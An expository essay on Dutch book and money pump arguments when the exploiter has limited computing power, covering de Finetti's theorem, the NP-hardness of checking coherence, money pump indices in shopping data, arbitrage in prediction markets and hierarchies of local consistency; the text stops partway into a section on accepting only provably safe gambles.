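# Dutch Books and Money Pumps Run by Computationally Bounded Exploiters

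## Dutch books, money pumps and what the exploiter is assumed to know

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to an agent at the agent's own prices, that together lose the agent money however things turn out. A money pump is a sequence of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves the agent with what it had at the start but less money. Philosophers and economists use Dutch books to test whether beliefs are rational and money pumps to test whether preferences are. The argument is that something is wrong with an agent's beliefs or preferences if somebody going only by them could take the agent's money for certain. The Dutch book argument goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Ramsey mentioned it only in passing in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". De Finetti built a theory of probability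 on it in the 1930s.

The exploiter is whoever chooses the bets or trades. In the classical versions of both arguments, the exploiter has unlimited computing power, which real bookmakers, traders and computer programs lack. If the exploiter's computing power is limited, an agent's safety depends on that limit. An agent may be safe from every exploiter with a given amount of computing power and still lose steadily to one with more.

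### Credences as prices

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. In the betting arguments, it sets the price at which an agent will buy or sell a bet. An agent with credence 0.6 in a claim will buy or sell, for 60 pence, a bet that pays £1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise.

Mahtani (2015), in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, describes Alan, who has credence 0.6 that all whales are mammals and credence 0.5 that not all whales are mammals. An exploiter sells him one share in each claim, for 60 pence and 50 pence. Exactly one share will pay out £1, so Alan loses 10 pence whether or not all whales are mammals. If his credences had been 0.4 and 0.5, the exploiter would have bought both shares from him for 90 pence and collected £1. This works unless the two credences add up to exactly 1.

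De Finetti's theorem extends this to any finite list of claims. In the version that Flaminio, Godo and Hosni (2014), in *On the logical structure of de Finetti's notion of event*, set out, the agent first posts a price Bᵢ for each claim on the list. The exploiter then picks a number Sᵢ for each claim. A positive number means that the exploiter buys that many shares from the agent, a negative one that the exploiter sells them to the agent. Write vᵢ = 1 if claim i is true and vᵢ = 0 if it is false. Once the bets pay out, the agent's balance is

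S₁(B₁ − v₁) + S₂(B₂ − v₂) + … + Sₖ(Bₖ − vₖ).

A Dutch book is a choice of the numbers Sᵢ that makes this balance negative in every possible world. A possible world is one consistent way for all the claims to be true or false. By the theorem, no Dutch book exists if and only if some probability distribution over the possible worlds gives each claim i the probability Bᵢ. An agent whose credences match such a distribution is coherent.

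The first case is an agent whose credences fit no distribution, where the theorem guarantees a Dutch book. Alan's two credences give the point (0.6, 0.5). The two possible worlds are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the distributions over them form the straight line segment between those points. Alan's point lies off this segment, and the direction of the shortest path from his point to the segment gives the exploiter the stakes. Here that direction is (−1, −1), so the exploiter sells him one share in each claim, which is the pair of bets that loses him 10 pence. With more claims, the segment becomes a many-sided solid. A flat surface still separates the solid from any point outside it, and the stakes still come from the direction that runs from the point towards that surface, at right angles to it.

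The converse is that no finite set of bets at a coherent agent's prices guarantees the agent a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia credits independent proofs to Lehman and Kemeny, both in 1955. If the agent's balance is averaged over the possible worlds, weighted by their probabilities, every term is zero because the average value of vᵢ is Bᵢ. A sum that averages to zero cannot be negative in every world, so the agent cannot be sure to lose. The argument for coherence depends on the converse as much as on the original theorem, because if coherent agents were also open to Dutch books, the threat of one would be no reason to become coherent.

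De Finetti's setup favors the exploiter, because the agent must post prices and accept every transaction, while the exploiter chooses which side of each bet to take. The sums are small enough to ignore how the value of a pound depends on the agent's wealth. Actual people can decline to bet, so many philosophers treat a Dutch book more as a sign of a flaw in how the agent values bets than as a threat. The agent finds each bet acceptable when considered alone, even though the set is certain to lose money.

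### Preferences that go round in a circle

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with an academic in 1955 who is considering three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at 5,000 dollars, B an associate professorship at 5,500 and C an assistant professorship at 6,000. The academic prefers A to B and B to C, because a little more prestige outweighs 500 dollars in pay. But the academic prefers C to A, because C pays 1,000 dollars more. The academic would pay 20 dollars to swap any of the contracts for one they prefer.

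The academic starts with contract A. The dean offers C in exchange for A and 20 dollars, then B for C and another 20, then A for B and 20 more. The academic accepts all three trades and ends up with A again, 60 dollars poorer. The dean can then repeat the cycle.

An obvious reply is that an academic who foresaw these trades would stop before completing the cycle, so the pump would fail. Suppose the dean announces the three offers in advance. The academic can reason that taking B will lead to buying A back, so the second offer is a choice between keeping C and ending up with A. The academic prefers C and stops there, having paid 20 dollars for something better than the original contract.

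Gustafsson answers with a different order of offers. The dean first proposes that the academic pay 20 dollars to keep A, with no further offers. If the academic refuses, the dean will offer B, and if the academic refuses that, C. This version works because the academic looks ahead and reasons backwards from the last offer, where the academic would take C over A. Refusing B therefore means getting C, and since the academic prefers B to C, the academic would take B. So refusing the first proposal means getting B, and the academic prefers A with 20 dollars less to B. The academic therefore pays, although refusing all three offers would have kept A for free.

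### Polynomial time and NP-hardness

Alan's exploiter had two possible worlds to consider, and the dean had three contracts. But with n separate yes-or-no claims there can be 2ⁿ possible worlds, and a Dutch book has to lose the agent money in all of them.

Computer scientists rate a method by how its running time grows with the size of the input. On a machine that performs a billion steps a second, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million steps for n = 100, or a thousandth of a second. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 1.3 × 10³⁰, or roughly 40 trillion years. A machine a thousand times faster would let the second method handle only about ten more claims in the same time.

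The n³ method runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. The 2ⁿ method takes exponential time. Polynomial time is the usual formal stand-in for feasible computation, though a rough one, since a method that takes n⁵⁰ steps runs in polynomial time but would be useless in practice.

For many problems, the only known methods take exponential time in the worst case, even though anybody can check a proposed answer quickly. The blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of searching for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a list of 300 names is easy, but finding one that works seems to require something close to trying every group of that size. A problem closer to betting is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a compound statement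 is possible. The statement is built from basic claims with "and", "or" and "not", and it is possible if some way of making the basic claims true or false makes the whole statement true.

The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a proof of a "yes" answer can be checked in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield polynomial-time methods for everything in NP. Satisfiability is NP-hard, and so is deciding whether a network contains a group of mutual friends of a given size. Tens of thousands of problems in NP are known to be NP-hard, and either all of them have polynomial-time methods or none do.

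Whether polynomial-time methods for them exist is the P versus NP problem, which MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems* lists as unsolved as of November 2026. Most computer scientists expect the answer to be no, according to *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026). In the same month Anthropic published a proof that settles an algebraic analogue of the problem (discussed in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP*, 2026), but not the problem itself. A proof that a task is NP-hard therefore shows that no polynomial-time method for it exists unless P equals NP. Such a proof also concerns the worst inputs of each size, and typical inputs may be much easier.

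### The hidden premise

Dutch book and money pump arguments both limit which facts the exploiter may use. Mahtani's Betty pays 50 pence for a share in "the coin landed heads" when a fair coin has landed tails out of her sight. She loses, but there is nothing wrong with her credences. An exploiter who had seen the coin could beat her every time, and that still wouldn't show a fault in them. Similarly, suppose someone's credence that rain will cancel the cricket rises from a half in the morning to three quarters at lunch because clouds have gathered. An exploiter who foresaw the change could buy a share from them at 50 pence and sell it back at 75 for a sure gain, but this cannot count against the agent either. Gustafsson likewise rules out money pumps in which the exploiter relies on knowledge of what will happen that the agent lacks.

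Mahtani imagines an exploiter who has a spreadsheet of the agent's claims and credences and no other information about the world. This exploiter can still profit from an agent who is unsure of her own credences. Charlotte has credence 0.75 that London is a capital city, but only credence 0.8 that her credence is 0.75. The exploiter can see from the spreadsheet that it is 0.75, so he can pay her 80 pence for a bet that pays £1 if it is, and collect the £1. Since it seems reasonable to be a little unsure of one's own credences, Mahtani proposes also hiding the meaning of every non-logical word. For all the exploiter can tell, "All whales are mammals" might then mean that all fish are pencils. Alan still loses his 10 pence under this rule, but the exploiter can no longer be sure of profiting from Charlotte.

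None of these restrictions limits the exploiter's logical ability. Flaminio and colleagues state that de Finetti's agent faces an opponent who will use every logical possibility of inflicting a sure loss, "no matter how computationally demanding this might be".

Consider what this does to an agent who accepts the ordinary rules of arithmetic and meets the sentence

193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927.

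The agent has not done the multiplication. It has credence 0.5 in the sentence and 0.5 in its negation, which add up to 1, so the trick that caught Alan does not work. But the sentence is true in every possible world where the rules of arithmetic hold, so an exploiter who has done the multiplication can buy a share from the agent for 50 pence and be certain to collect £1. This is a Dutch book made of a single bet. An exploiter who has not done the multiplication cannot tell which side of the bet is certain to win, because the agent's credences do not show it. The two exploiters have the same information about the world, but one has done a few more minutes of arithmetic.

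The exploiter has to know which combinations of claims are possible, and the theorem takes the list of possible worlds as given. Which agents count as coherent depends on that list. If the probability axioms require certainty only about tautologies, the statements that truth tables can establish, an agent could obey them and still doubt that if a particular thing is red then something is red. That is a logical truth but not a tautology, and anyone who noticed the agent's doubt could take its money. Adding worlds where the multiplication comes out differently would make the arithmetical agent coherent by definition (some philosophers have taken roughly this approach), but someone who had done the multiplication could still exploit it.

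*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) extends the point beyond multiplication with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from 1 + 1 = 2, in the sense that there is no possible world where 1 + 1 = 2 and the claim is false. An agent that obeys the laws of probability can't be less sure of a consequence than of what it follows from, so a coherent agent must then be as sure of that digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. The same reasoning applies to every other consequence, so classical coherence requires logical omniscience, which means knowing every logical consequence of what one believes.

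No feasible method is known for meeting this requirement. Even for statements built only with "and", "or" and "not", an omniscient agent would have to solve every satisfiability problem that it had credences about. For languages that can also express "all" and "some", no general procedure, however slow, can decide which sentences are logical truths. *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking 2012, first published in 1967) begins with the more everyday objection that someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute it to comply with the theory, even where the computation costs more than the prize.

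Kennedy and Chihara observed in 1979 that an agent with incoherent prices may lose no money if constructing a Dutch book against it requires knowing a very complicated logical truth. For example, an agent that hasn't computed a particular digit of π can be exploited over that digit only by someone who has. The classical argument assumes that such an exploiter exists for every sentence, however long. Without that assumption, the theorem no longer determines which agents are safe, and it is unclear what coherence means when exploiters also have limited computing power.

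## How hard it is to find a Dutch book or a money pump

An exploiter who can list every possible world can find the best Dutch book by a routine calculation. But each new claim can double the number of worlds, and nobody knows a fast general method for when there are too many to list. Money pumps are easier to find, at least when the options can be listed.

### Guaranteed profit

Alan, whose credences in a claim and its negation were 0.6 and 0.5, would lose twice as much if the exploiter sold him two shares in each instead of one. So the size of a sure win means little without a limit on the stakes. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, set the limit at one share in total, counting both purchases and sales, and allow fractions of a share. The guaranteed profit is the most the exploiter can be sure of winning within this limit, whichever possible world is actual.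 Against Alan it is 0.05, because the exploiter can sell him half a share in each claim for a total of 55 pence and pay out 50 pence.

The exploiter's profit in each world is the agent's balance from de Finetti's theorem with the sign reversed. The exploiter wants the stakes that maximize its profit in the worst world. Finding them means solving a linear program, a problem of maximizing a weighted sum of unknowns under limits on weighted sums of those unknowns. The unknowns are the stakes and a number t. The exploiter maximizes t, subject to the limit on the total stake and the requirement that the profit in every world be at least t. Computers solve linear programs in polynomial time.

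Andrews and Sarkar applied this to probabilities that language models gave for stock returns. In one case, a model gave probability 0.4000 that the next day's return would be within one standard deviation below zero, 0.3833 that it would be within one standard deviation above zero, and 0.8167 for the range covering both. The probabilities of the two narrow ranges should add up to that of the wide one, but they come to only 0.7833. The linear program's solution is to buy a third of a share in each narrow range and sell a third of a share in the wide one. The exploiter collects a third and pays out a third if the return lands in either narrow range, and no bet pays if it lands elsewhere. In every case the exploiter keeps the difference in price, (0.8167 − 0.7833)/3, or 0.0111.

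The guaranteed profit also measures how far the prices are from being coherent. Andrews and Sarkar show that it equals the smallest d for which some coherent set of prices differs from the agent's by at most d on every claim. In the example, raising both narrow prices by 0.0111 and lowering the wide one by 0.0111 makes the narrow prices add up to the wide one. No smaller d would work, because the three changes together must close a gap of 0.0334.

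One half of the proof extends the averaging argument that shows coherent agents can't be Dutch booked. If some coherent prices lie within d of the agent's, the exploiter's average profit under the probability distribution that gives those coherent prices is at most d per share, and its profit in the worst world can't exceed that average. The other half uses the minimax theorem of game theory to show that the exploiter can always guarantee a profit of d per share.

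An agent can be inaccurate even if the exploiter's guaranteed profit is zero. For example, an agent who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent is coherent. The guaranteed profit also depends on which claims the exploiter asks about. Adding claims can never lower it, because the exploiter can stake nothing on the new ones.

The linear program needs one constraint for each world. With four possible ranges for each day's return, there are 4 worlds for one day, 256 for four days, and more than 10¹⁸ for thirty days.

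### Prices built from a logical formula

A construction from satisfiability shows that this growth is a real obstacle. It uses a formula made of m clauses joined by "and", where each clause consists of basic claims or their negations joined by "or". Satisfiability is NP-hard even for formulas of this form. The agent in the construction prices every clause at 1.

These prices are coherent exactly when the formula is satisfiable. If some world makes every clause true, the distribution that puts all its probability on that world gives every clause probability 1. If no world does, every world makes at least one clause false, so an exploiter who sells the agent one share in each clause takes in m and pays out at most m − 1. For example, the clauses "A or B", "A or not B", "not A or B" and "not A or not B" cannot all be true, and each of the four possible worlds makes exactly one of them false.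 The exploiter takes in 4 and pays out 3, for a sure profit of 1, or 0.25 per unit of stake.

A fast method for telling whether prices are coherent would also be a fast method for satisfiability. The book is easy to write down, since the exploiter always sells one share of each clause, but it is hard to know whether the book is certain to win. If the agent's price for each clause is exactly 1, the exploiter can sell without knowing whether the formula is satisfiable, because each share pays at most 1 and the sale cannot lose money. If the price for each of the m clauses is instead 1 − 1/(2m), the same sale brings in m − ½. It then wins at least ½ if the formula is unsatisfiable and loses ½ in any world that satisfies it, so an exploiter who cannot solve the satisfiability problem cannot tell whether the sale is a sure win or a gamble.

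The general problem, which logicians call probabilistic satisfiability, is to decide whether any probability distribution over the possible worlds gives every formula in a list its stated probability. By de Finetti's theorem, this is the same as deciding whether the prices are coherent. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (Finger 2019) gives the example of a doctor who is certain that every patient with a disease has at least two of three genes, but believes that each gene occurs in 60 percent of patients. The percentages imply an average of 1.8 genes per patient, when the average must be at least 2. The exploiter sells the doctor a share in each of "gene 1 or gene 2", "gene 1 or gene 3" and "gene 2 or gene 3" at a price of 1, and buys a share in each gene from the doctor at 0.6. The exploiter then gains at least 0.20 in all eight possible worlds.

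Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou proved in 1988 that probabilistic satisfiability is NP-complete. Finger notes that it remains NP-complete even for some kinds of formula whose ordinary satisfiability is easy to decide. The problem is in NP because coherent prices always have a short proof of coherence. If some probability distribution fits k prices, so does one that gives positive probability to at most k + 1 worlds. For 100 claims, the proof can be a list of at most 101 worlds with their probabilities, which anyone can check.

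An exploiter who has a Dutch book may have no short proof that it is one. A single world in which the book fails to win is enough to refute it, but confirming it requires ruling out every such world, and nobody knows a general way to do that with short proofs.

Doty (2026), in *Arbitrage Opportunities Correspond to Probability Inequality Identities*, makes the link to logic exact, with proofs checked by the proof assistant Isabelle. The link is to MaxSAT, the problem of finding the largest number of statements on a list that can be true together. An exploiter who sells one share in each statement is sure to win exactly when the prices add up to more than that number. The rule also covers purchases, because buying a share in A for 0.40 has the same effect as selling a share in "not A" for 0.60.

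In Doty's example, an exploiter can buy A for 0.40 and B for 0.50, and can sell "A and B" for 0.30 and "A or B" for 0.70. Buying a statement is equivalent to selling its negation, so the exploiter can be treated as selling "not A" for 0.60, "not B" for 0.50, "A and B" for 0.30 and "A or B" for 0.70, for a total of 2.10. At most two of these four statements can be true together, so the exploiter pays out at most 2 and is sure of a 0.10 profit. The prices break the law that the probabilities of A and B have the same sum as those of "A and B" and "A or B". Doty proves that every such sure profit corresponds to some inequality that all probability distributions obey.

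Practical programs avoid listing all the worlds. In the method Finger describes, the program starts with a few worlds and finds the mixture of them that comes closest to fitting the prices. It then uses a satisfiability solver to look for another world that would improve the fit, adds it and repeats. If no such world exists and the fit is still imperfect, the prices are incoherent. The program always finishes, but nobody has proved a polynomial limit on the number of rounds, which could in principle grow as 2ᵏ.

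### Finding a cycle of preferences

If an agent has a strict preference between every two options on a list, any cycle in those preferences implies a cycle of three. Take a longer cycle in which the agent prefers A to B and B to C. If the agent also prefers C to A, these three options form a cycle. If the agent prefers A to C, removing B leaves a cycle with one option fewer. Repeating this step must end in a cycle of three. An exploiter therefore only has to check triples, and a computer can quickly check the roughly 166 million triples in a list of a thousand options. If the agent has no preference between some pairs, the shortest cycle may be longer, but standard methods still find a cycle in polynomial time.

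An agent may be better protected when the options are too numerous to list. For example, each option might consist of a medal (gold, silver or bronze) and an assignment of true or false to each of n basic claims. The agent ranks options with different assignments in alphabetical order of assignment. Within one assignment, the agent prefers gold to silver, silver to bronze and gold to bronze, except that if the assignment satisfies a certain formula, the agent prefers bronze to gold. Comparing any two options is quick, but every cycle runs through an assignment that satisfies the formula, so finding a money pump means solving a satisfiability problem. Once the exploiter has the cycle, three comparisons are enough to confirm it, unlike with a Dutch book.

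### Money pumps in shopping data

Economists look for money pumps in records of what people buy. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when another was affordable, the purchase reveals a preference for the first. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) gives an example of a shopper who makes three trips, facing different prices and buying a different basket each time. The table shows what each basket would have cost on each trip.

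| | Basket 1 | Basket 2 | Basket 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip 1 (bought basket 1) | 11 | 8 | 15 |
| Trip 2 (bought basket 2) | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Trip 3 (bought basket 3) | 12 | 13 | 15 |

On the first trip, the shopper paid 11 for basket 1 when basket 2 cost 8. On the second trip, the shopper paid 9 for basket 2 when basket 1 cost 7. These choices form a cycle. An exploiter could buy basket 2 at the first trip's prices and basket 1 at the second trip's prices for a total of 15, then sell both to the shopper for the 20 the shopper paid. The money pump index of a cycle, which Echenique and colleagues proposed in 2011, is the exploiter's profit as a share of the shopper's spending. Here it is 5/20, or 0.250.

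Baskets 2 and 3 form another cycle, with an index of 3/24, or 0.125. A third cycle includes all three baskets and has an index of 7/35, or 0.200. Baskets 1 and 3 do not form a cycle by themselves, because basket 3 cost more on the first trip than the shopper spent.

How hard the index is to compute depends on how one summarizes the cycles. An efficient method finds the largest and smallest values, here 0.250 and 0.125. Computing the mean (0.1917) or the median (0.200) is NP-hard, as Smeulders and colleagues proved in 2013. With 25 shopping trips, there are more than a trillion possible cycles of length ten. This hardness does not protect the shopper, because an exploiter wants the most profitable cycle, not the average one.

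Kader estimates the mean by sampling random orderings of the n trips and taking (n − 1)² cycles from each. Some cycles are runs of consecutive trips closed with a step back to the start, and the rest pair up trips that are not next to each other. Short cycles appear in more orderings than long ones, so the method gives them less weight. In the three-trip example, each cycle of two appears in all six orderings and each cycle of three in only three of them. Weighting them by 1/6 and 1/3 gives the exact mean of 0.1917. For longer records, Kader uses only a sample of the orderings, and the estimate approaches the true mean as the sample grows. On supermarket data for 396 households with inconsistent purchases, the estimates took seconds to compute and came close to those earlier researchers obtained from cycles of at most four trips.

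With other measures of consistency, too, a fault can be easier to detect than to measure. Standard methods quickly decide whether a shopper's record contains any inconsistency. But Boodaghians and Vetta (2015), in *Testing Consumer Rationality using Perfect Graphs and Oriented Discs*, studied the problem of finding the fewest purchases to delete so that the rest are consistent. They found a polynomial-time method for markets with two goods and proved the problem NP-complete for three. He and Hu (2026), in *A Polynomial-Time Test for Peak-Oriented Rationalizability*, report that a yes-or-no consistency test based on surveys takes polynomial time, but finding how much of the data is consistent is NP-hard.

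### Hard cases and ordinary ones

A given agent's mistakes may be nothing like the worst cases behind these hardness proofs. Suppose an agent prices a million clauses at 1, including both "it will rain" and "it will not rain". Anyone who notices those two can take the agent's money without checking the rest. Maymin (2009) points out in *Markets are efficient if and only if P = NP* that modern solvers handle many common cases of even satisfiability itself far faster than the worst case would suggest.

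A large number of worlds does not always make the problem hard, either. Ten horses can finish a race in 3,628,800 orders, but checking the prices of bets of the form "horse A finishes in place N" takes only twenty sums, because these prices are coherent exactly when each horse's prices add up to 1 and each place's prices do too. If one horse's prices add up to 1.1, the exploiter sells a share in each of its possible places. Chen, Fortnow and colleagues (2008), in *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers*, report that a polynomial-time method finds riskless combinations of these bets, but that the same task is NP-hard for bets of the form "horse A beats horse B".

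Chen and colleagues studied combinatorial prediction markets, where people bet on many logically related claims through one central operator. The operator's task can be harder than the exploiter's. A standard automated market maker keeps a probability distribution over all outcomes and updates it after every trade. Chen and colleagues proved that computing its prices is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a satisfiability problem, even when people can bet only on finishing places. *Efficiency of Constant Log Utility Market Makers* (2025) extends the result to a wider family of market makers. In practice, operators often price related bets separately. At a racetrack, for example, money bet on a horse to win does not directly change the odds that it will finish in the top two, though logically it should.

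In *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming*, Kroer, Dudík and colleagues (2016) tested whether ordinary cases are easier, using bets from a play-money market on the 2010 American college basketball tournament. The tournament's 63 games have 2⁶³ possible outcomes, about nine billion billion, but a few constraints can rule out many of them at once. For example, Duke and Cornell could not both win five games, because they would have met in the fifth round. So the prices of bets on Duke winning exactly five games, Duke winning six, Cornell winning exactly five and Cornell winning six must add up to no more than 1. If the two teams' bets were priced in separate markets, the total could easily be higher.

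Kroer and colleagues gave such constraints to an integer-programming solver, which searches for the best whole-number solution and can take exponential time in the worst case. They tested it on about 88,000 trades in 5,000 different bets. Even at full size, the solver quickly worked out which bets had been settled by the games already played. Removing the remaining incoherence was sometimes too slow to be useful. Once this removal became fast enough, it produced more accurate prices than a method that needs less computation but catches only some of the incoherence. In *A Combinatorial Prediction Market for the US Elections*, Lahaie describes a live market for the 2012 election that used this kind of partial removal and drew hundreds of users.

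Markets with real money offer a rougher test, since traders there have a reason to look for Dutch books. Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, estimated that traders on the prediction market Polymarket made about $40 million from incoherent prices on questions that closed between April 2024 and April 2025. Nearly all of it came from sets of mutually exclusive outcomes whose prices did not add up to 1, which anyone can detect by adding them up. Only about $95,000 came from logical links between separate markets. Those links took more work to find, and the researchers screened 46,360 pairs of markets about the 2024 US election with a language model, then checked 374 candidates by hand and kept 13.

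The total depends heavily on what counts as exploitation. In *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026) counted only trades they could tie to a specific way of collecting the profit, and found $291,424 for the same period. They left out gaps between the "yes" and "no" prices of a single question, which look like errors in the data feed.

Traders' small profits from linked markets could mean that they miss the links or that there is little money to be made from them. Basketball betting gives some support to the second explanation. In *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026) examined 173 games and found 7 chances for a sure profit within a single market, which lasted a median of 3.6 seconds. They found 290 across linked markets, but about three quarters of these were limited to an average of 14.8 shares.

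A Dutch book can also stay open after traders have seen it. Some incoherent prices on Polymarket let a trader collect the profit immediately through the exchange's conversion tool, while others tie up the trader's money until the event is over. In order-book data from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues found 36 episodes where the tool worked and 2,098 where it did not. Traders can spot either kind by adding up prices, so the difficulty of the computation cannot explain the difference.

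## Defining coherence against a limited class of exploiters

An agent is unexploitable relative to a class of exploiters if no exploiter in the class can succeed against it. For a single agent with a fixed list of prices, it doesn't work to define the class as all exploiters that run in polynomial time, because for any Dutch book against the agent, there is a one-line program that prints it almost instantly. For example, if an agent has credence 0.5 in a true multiplication, the program "buy one share in that claim" beats it without doing any arithmetic. That program belongs to the class even if nobody knows it is the right one to run.

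A definition can avoid this problem in several ways. It can limit the books, for example by capping the number of claims that one book may link. It can count only books whose sure profit has a proof of some easily checked kind. Or it can have the agent face an endless stream of new claims, so that no program can contain all the answers in advance. Logical induction uses this last approach, with exploiters that run in polynomial time.

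### Choices that change the verdict

The definition must also specify what the exploiter sees. Suppose an agent tosses a coin every morning to set its prices for two shares, one paying £1 if it rains that day and the other paying £1 if it stays dry. It prices each share at £0.55 after heads and £0.45 after tails. An exploiter who sees the prices before trading sells the agent both shares after heads and buys both after tails, for a certain profit of 10 pence a day. An exploiter who must choose whether to buy or sell both shares before the prices appear is as likely to lose 10 pence as to gain it. If the coin is really a formula in the agent's program that produces random-looking numbers, an exploiter with a copy of the program can run the formula in advance and again make a certain 10 pence a day.

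The exploiter may also be able to ask the same question in two ways. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) considers a language model trained on two authors, one who asserts a claim and one who denies it. Suppose each author has a recognizable style and writes 70 percent of the text in that style, while the other author writes the rest. A model that learned these statistics perfectly would give the claim probability 0.7 when asked in the first author's style and 0.3 when asked in the second's. Within each style, its prices for the claim and its negation add up to 1. But an exploiter who can use both styles can sell the model a share in the claim for 70 pence, buy one from it for 30, and keep 40 pence whether or not the claim is true.

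The model may not have made a mistake, since the style is evidence about who is writing. Dragonevskiy replies that the person asking chooses the style freely, so it is not evidence about the claim itself. On this view, the model predicts text correctly but is a bad source of credences. Whether it counts as exploitable depends on which phrasings one treats as the same question.

Success for an exploiter can mean a sure profit, as in a Dutch book, or an unlimited gain at limited risk. For example, an agent might price heads at 0.5 on every toss of a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. No set of bets at these prices guarantees a profit, because any run of tosses is possible. But an exploiter who bets a fifth of its money on heads each time can never lose more than it started with, and in the long run its money doubles about every 34 tosses.

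The verdicts are reversed for an agent that is certain to lose 10 pence a day for a year and then corrects its prices for good. Exploiters can make a Dutch book against it on each of the 365 days, but if they may trade only one share of each claim a day, no exploiter can ever take more than £36.50 from it. A definition based on unlimited gain therefore classes the agent as safe, while one with a horizon of a year and a threshold of £10 classes it as exploitable.

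A threshold on guaranteed profit can also miss a steady loss. Suppose an agent's prices for each claim and its negation add up to 1.002. An exploiter who sells the agent both bets is guaranteed a profit of 0.002, which is below a threshold of 0.01, but an exploiter who repeats the trade on new claims every day will eventually win any sum.

### Exploiters who can link only a few claims

The easiest limit to analyze is one on the number of claims in a book. Suppose an agent prices three claims at 0.9 each: that it will rain, that the match will go ahead, and that those two things will not both happen. Any two of these claims can be true together, but not all three.

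An exploiter who can combine only two claims has no Dutch book here, because the agent's prices for any pair fit a distribution that gives probability 0.8 to both being true and 0.1 to each case where only one is. An exploiter who can combine all three can sell the agent one share in each claim for a total of 2.70 and pay out at most 2. The profit is at least 0.70 on three shares, or about 0.233 per unit of stake.

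The same thing happens for any limit k on the number of claims an exploiter can trade. Suppose the agent prices k + 1 claims at p each, where any k of them can be true together but all k + 1 cannot. An exploiter that sells the agent all of them collects (k + 1)p and pays out at most k, so it is guaranteed a profit of at least (k + 1)p − k whenever p is greater than k/(k + 1). The agent is safe against an exploiter limited to k claims, because a probability distribution fits the prices of any k of them. It gives probability 1 − p to each of the k cases where exactly one of those claims is false, and the remaining 1 − k(1 − p) to the case where they are all true. Each claim is then false with probability 1 − p, as its price requires. The four clauses about A and B, each priced at 1, were an example with k = 3.

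Dragonevskiy sorts exploiters into levels, where an exploiter at level k may combine at most k claims. An agent is unexploitable at level k exactly when its prices are locally consistent, meaning that for every set of at most k claims, some probability distribution over their possible truth values fits the agent's prices. Different sets may need different distributions. In the rain example, some distribution fits each pair of prices, but no single distribution fits all three.

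The proof uses the fact that a book pays the same in any two worlds that agree about the claims in it. An exploiter betting on k claims can therefore ignore everything else about the worlds, and de Finetti's theorem applies to those k claims as if they were the whole list. So does the result that the guaranteed profit equals the distance to the nearest coherent prices. A level-k exploiter's maximum guaranteed profit is the largest such distance over all sets of at most k claims, and it is zero only if the prices on every such set are coherent.

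The levels are nested, because an exploiter allowed one more claim can always stake nothing on it. The guaranteed profit therefore never falls as k rises. When k reaches the number of claims on the list, local consistency becomes full coherence.

For any fixed k, a computer can check the level in polynomial time, because the number of sets grows no faster than the kth power of the number of claims. A list of 100 claims contains 161,700 sets of three, and each set has at most eight combinations of truth values, so the check consists of 161,700 very small linear programs. The check soon becomes impractical as k grows, because the same list has about 17 trillion sets of ten. Checking full coherence is still NP-complete. Dragonevskiy acknowledges that the mathematics is older. Sherali and Adams, for example, published a similar hierarchy for optimization problems in 1990. Dragonevskiy's contribution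 is to interpret each level as a class of exploiters.

The polynomial-time check assumes that someone can list which combinations of truth values are possible. Even for a single claim about the result of a long multiplication, this requires doing the arithmetic. Dragonevskiy avoids this by allowing only sets of claims that fit a known pattern of inference, such as a claim and its negation or two premises and their conclusion. The form of the pattern then determines which combinations are possible. However, a Dutch book that fits none of the patterns will go unnoticed at every level.

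The level at which an exploiter can succeed also depends on which claims the agent has to price. Suppose an agent gives 0.9 to each of these four:

- it will rain;
- it will not rain without the pitch flooding;
- the pitch will not flood without the match being cancelled;
- the match will not be cancelled.

Any three of the four claims can be true together, but all four cannot, so only an exploiter who can combine four claims has a Dutch book. Suppose the exploiter can also ask the agent for a price, b, on "the pitch will flood". It can then sell the agent the first two claims and buy the new one, for a guaranteed profit of 0.8 − b, or sell the new claim and the last two, for a guaranteed profit of b − 0.2. These profits sum to 0.6, so at least one of them is 0.3 or more whatever b is. An exploiter limited to three claims can therefore guarantee a profit by asking for a price on this intermediate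 claim.

The NP-completeness result concerns checking an arbitrary list of prices, and an agent that chooses its own prices may have an easier task. For example, an agent could assume that every basic claim is true and price each compound statement at 1 or 0 by working out its truth value. This takes little time and the prices are perfectly coherent, though useless. Dragonevskiy's inference that any agent with limited computing power can be coherent only up to some level therefore does not follow from the result. Coherence is harder to achieve when the prices must also reflect what the agent has learned. If it has good evidence for each of a thousand clauses and prices them accordingly, it may be unable to tell whether those prices are coherent.

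### Accepting only what one can prove safe

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2019), in *Computational Complexity and the Nature of Quantum Mechanics (Extended version)*, put the limit on proofs instead. They describe an agent by the gambles it accepts, where a gamble fixes a payoff, positive or negative, for each possible state of the world. A classical agent accepts every gamble that can never lose. It also accepts any sum or positive multiple of gambles it accepts. The agent is coherent if these rules never lead it to accept a gamble that loses in every state.

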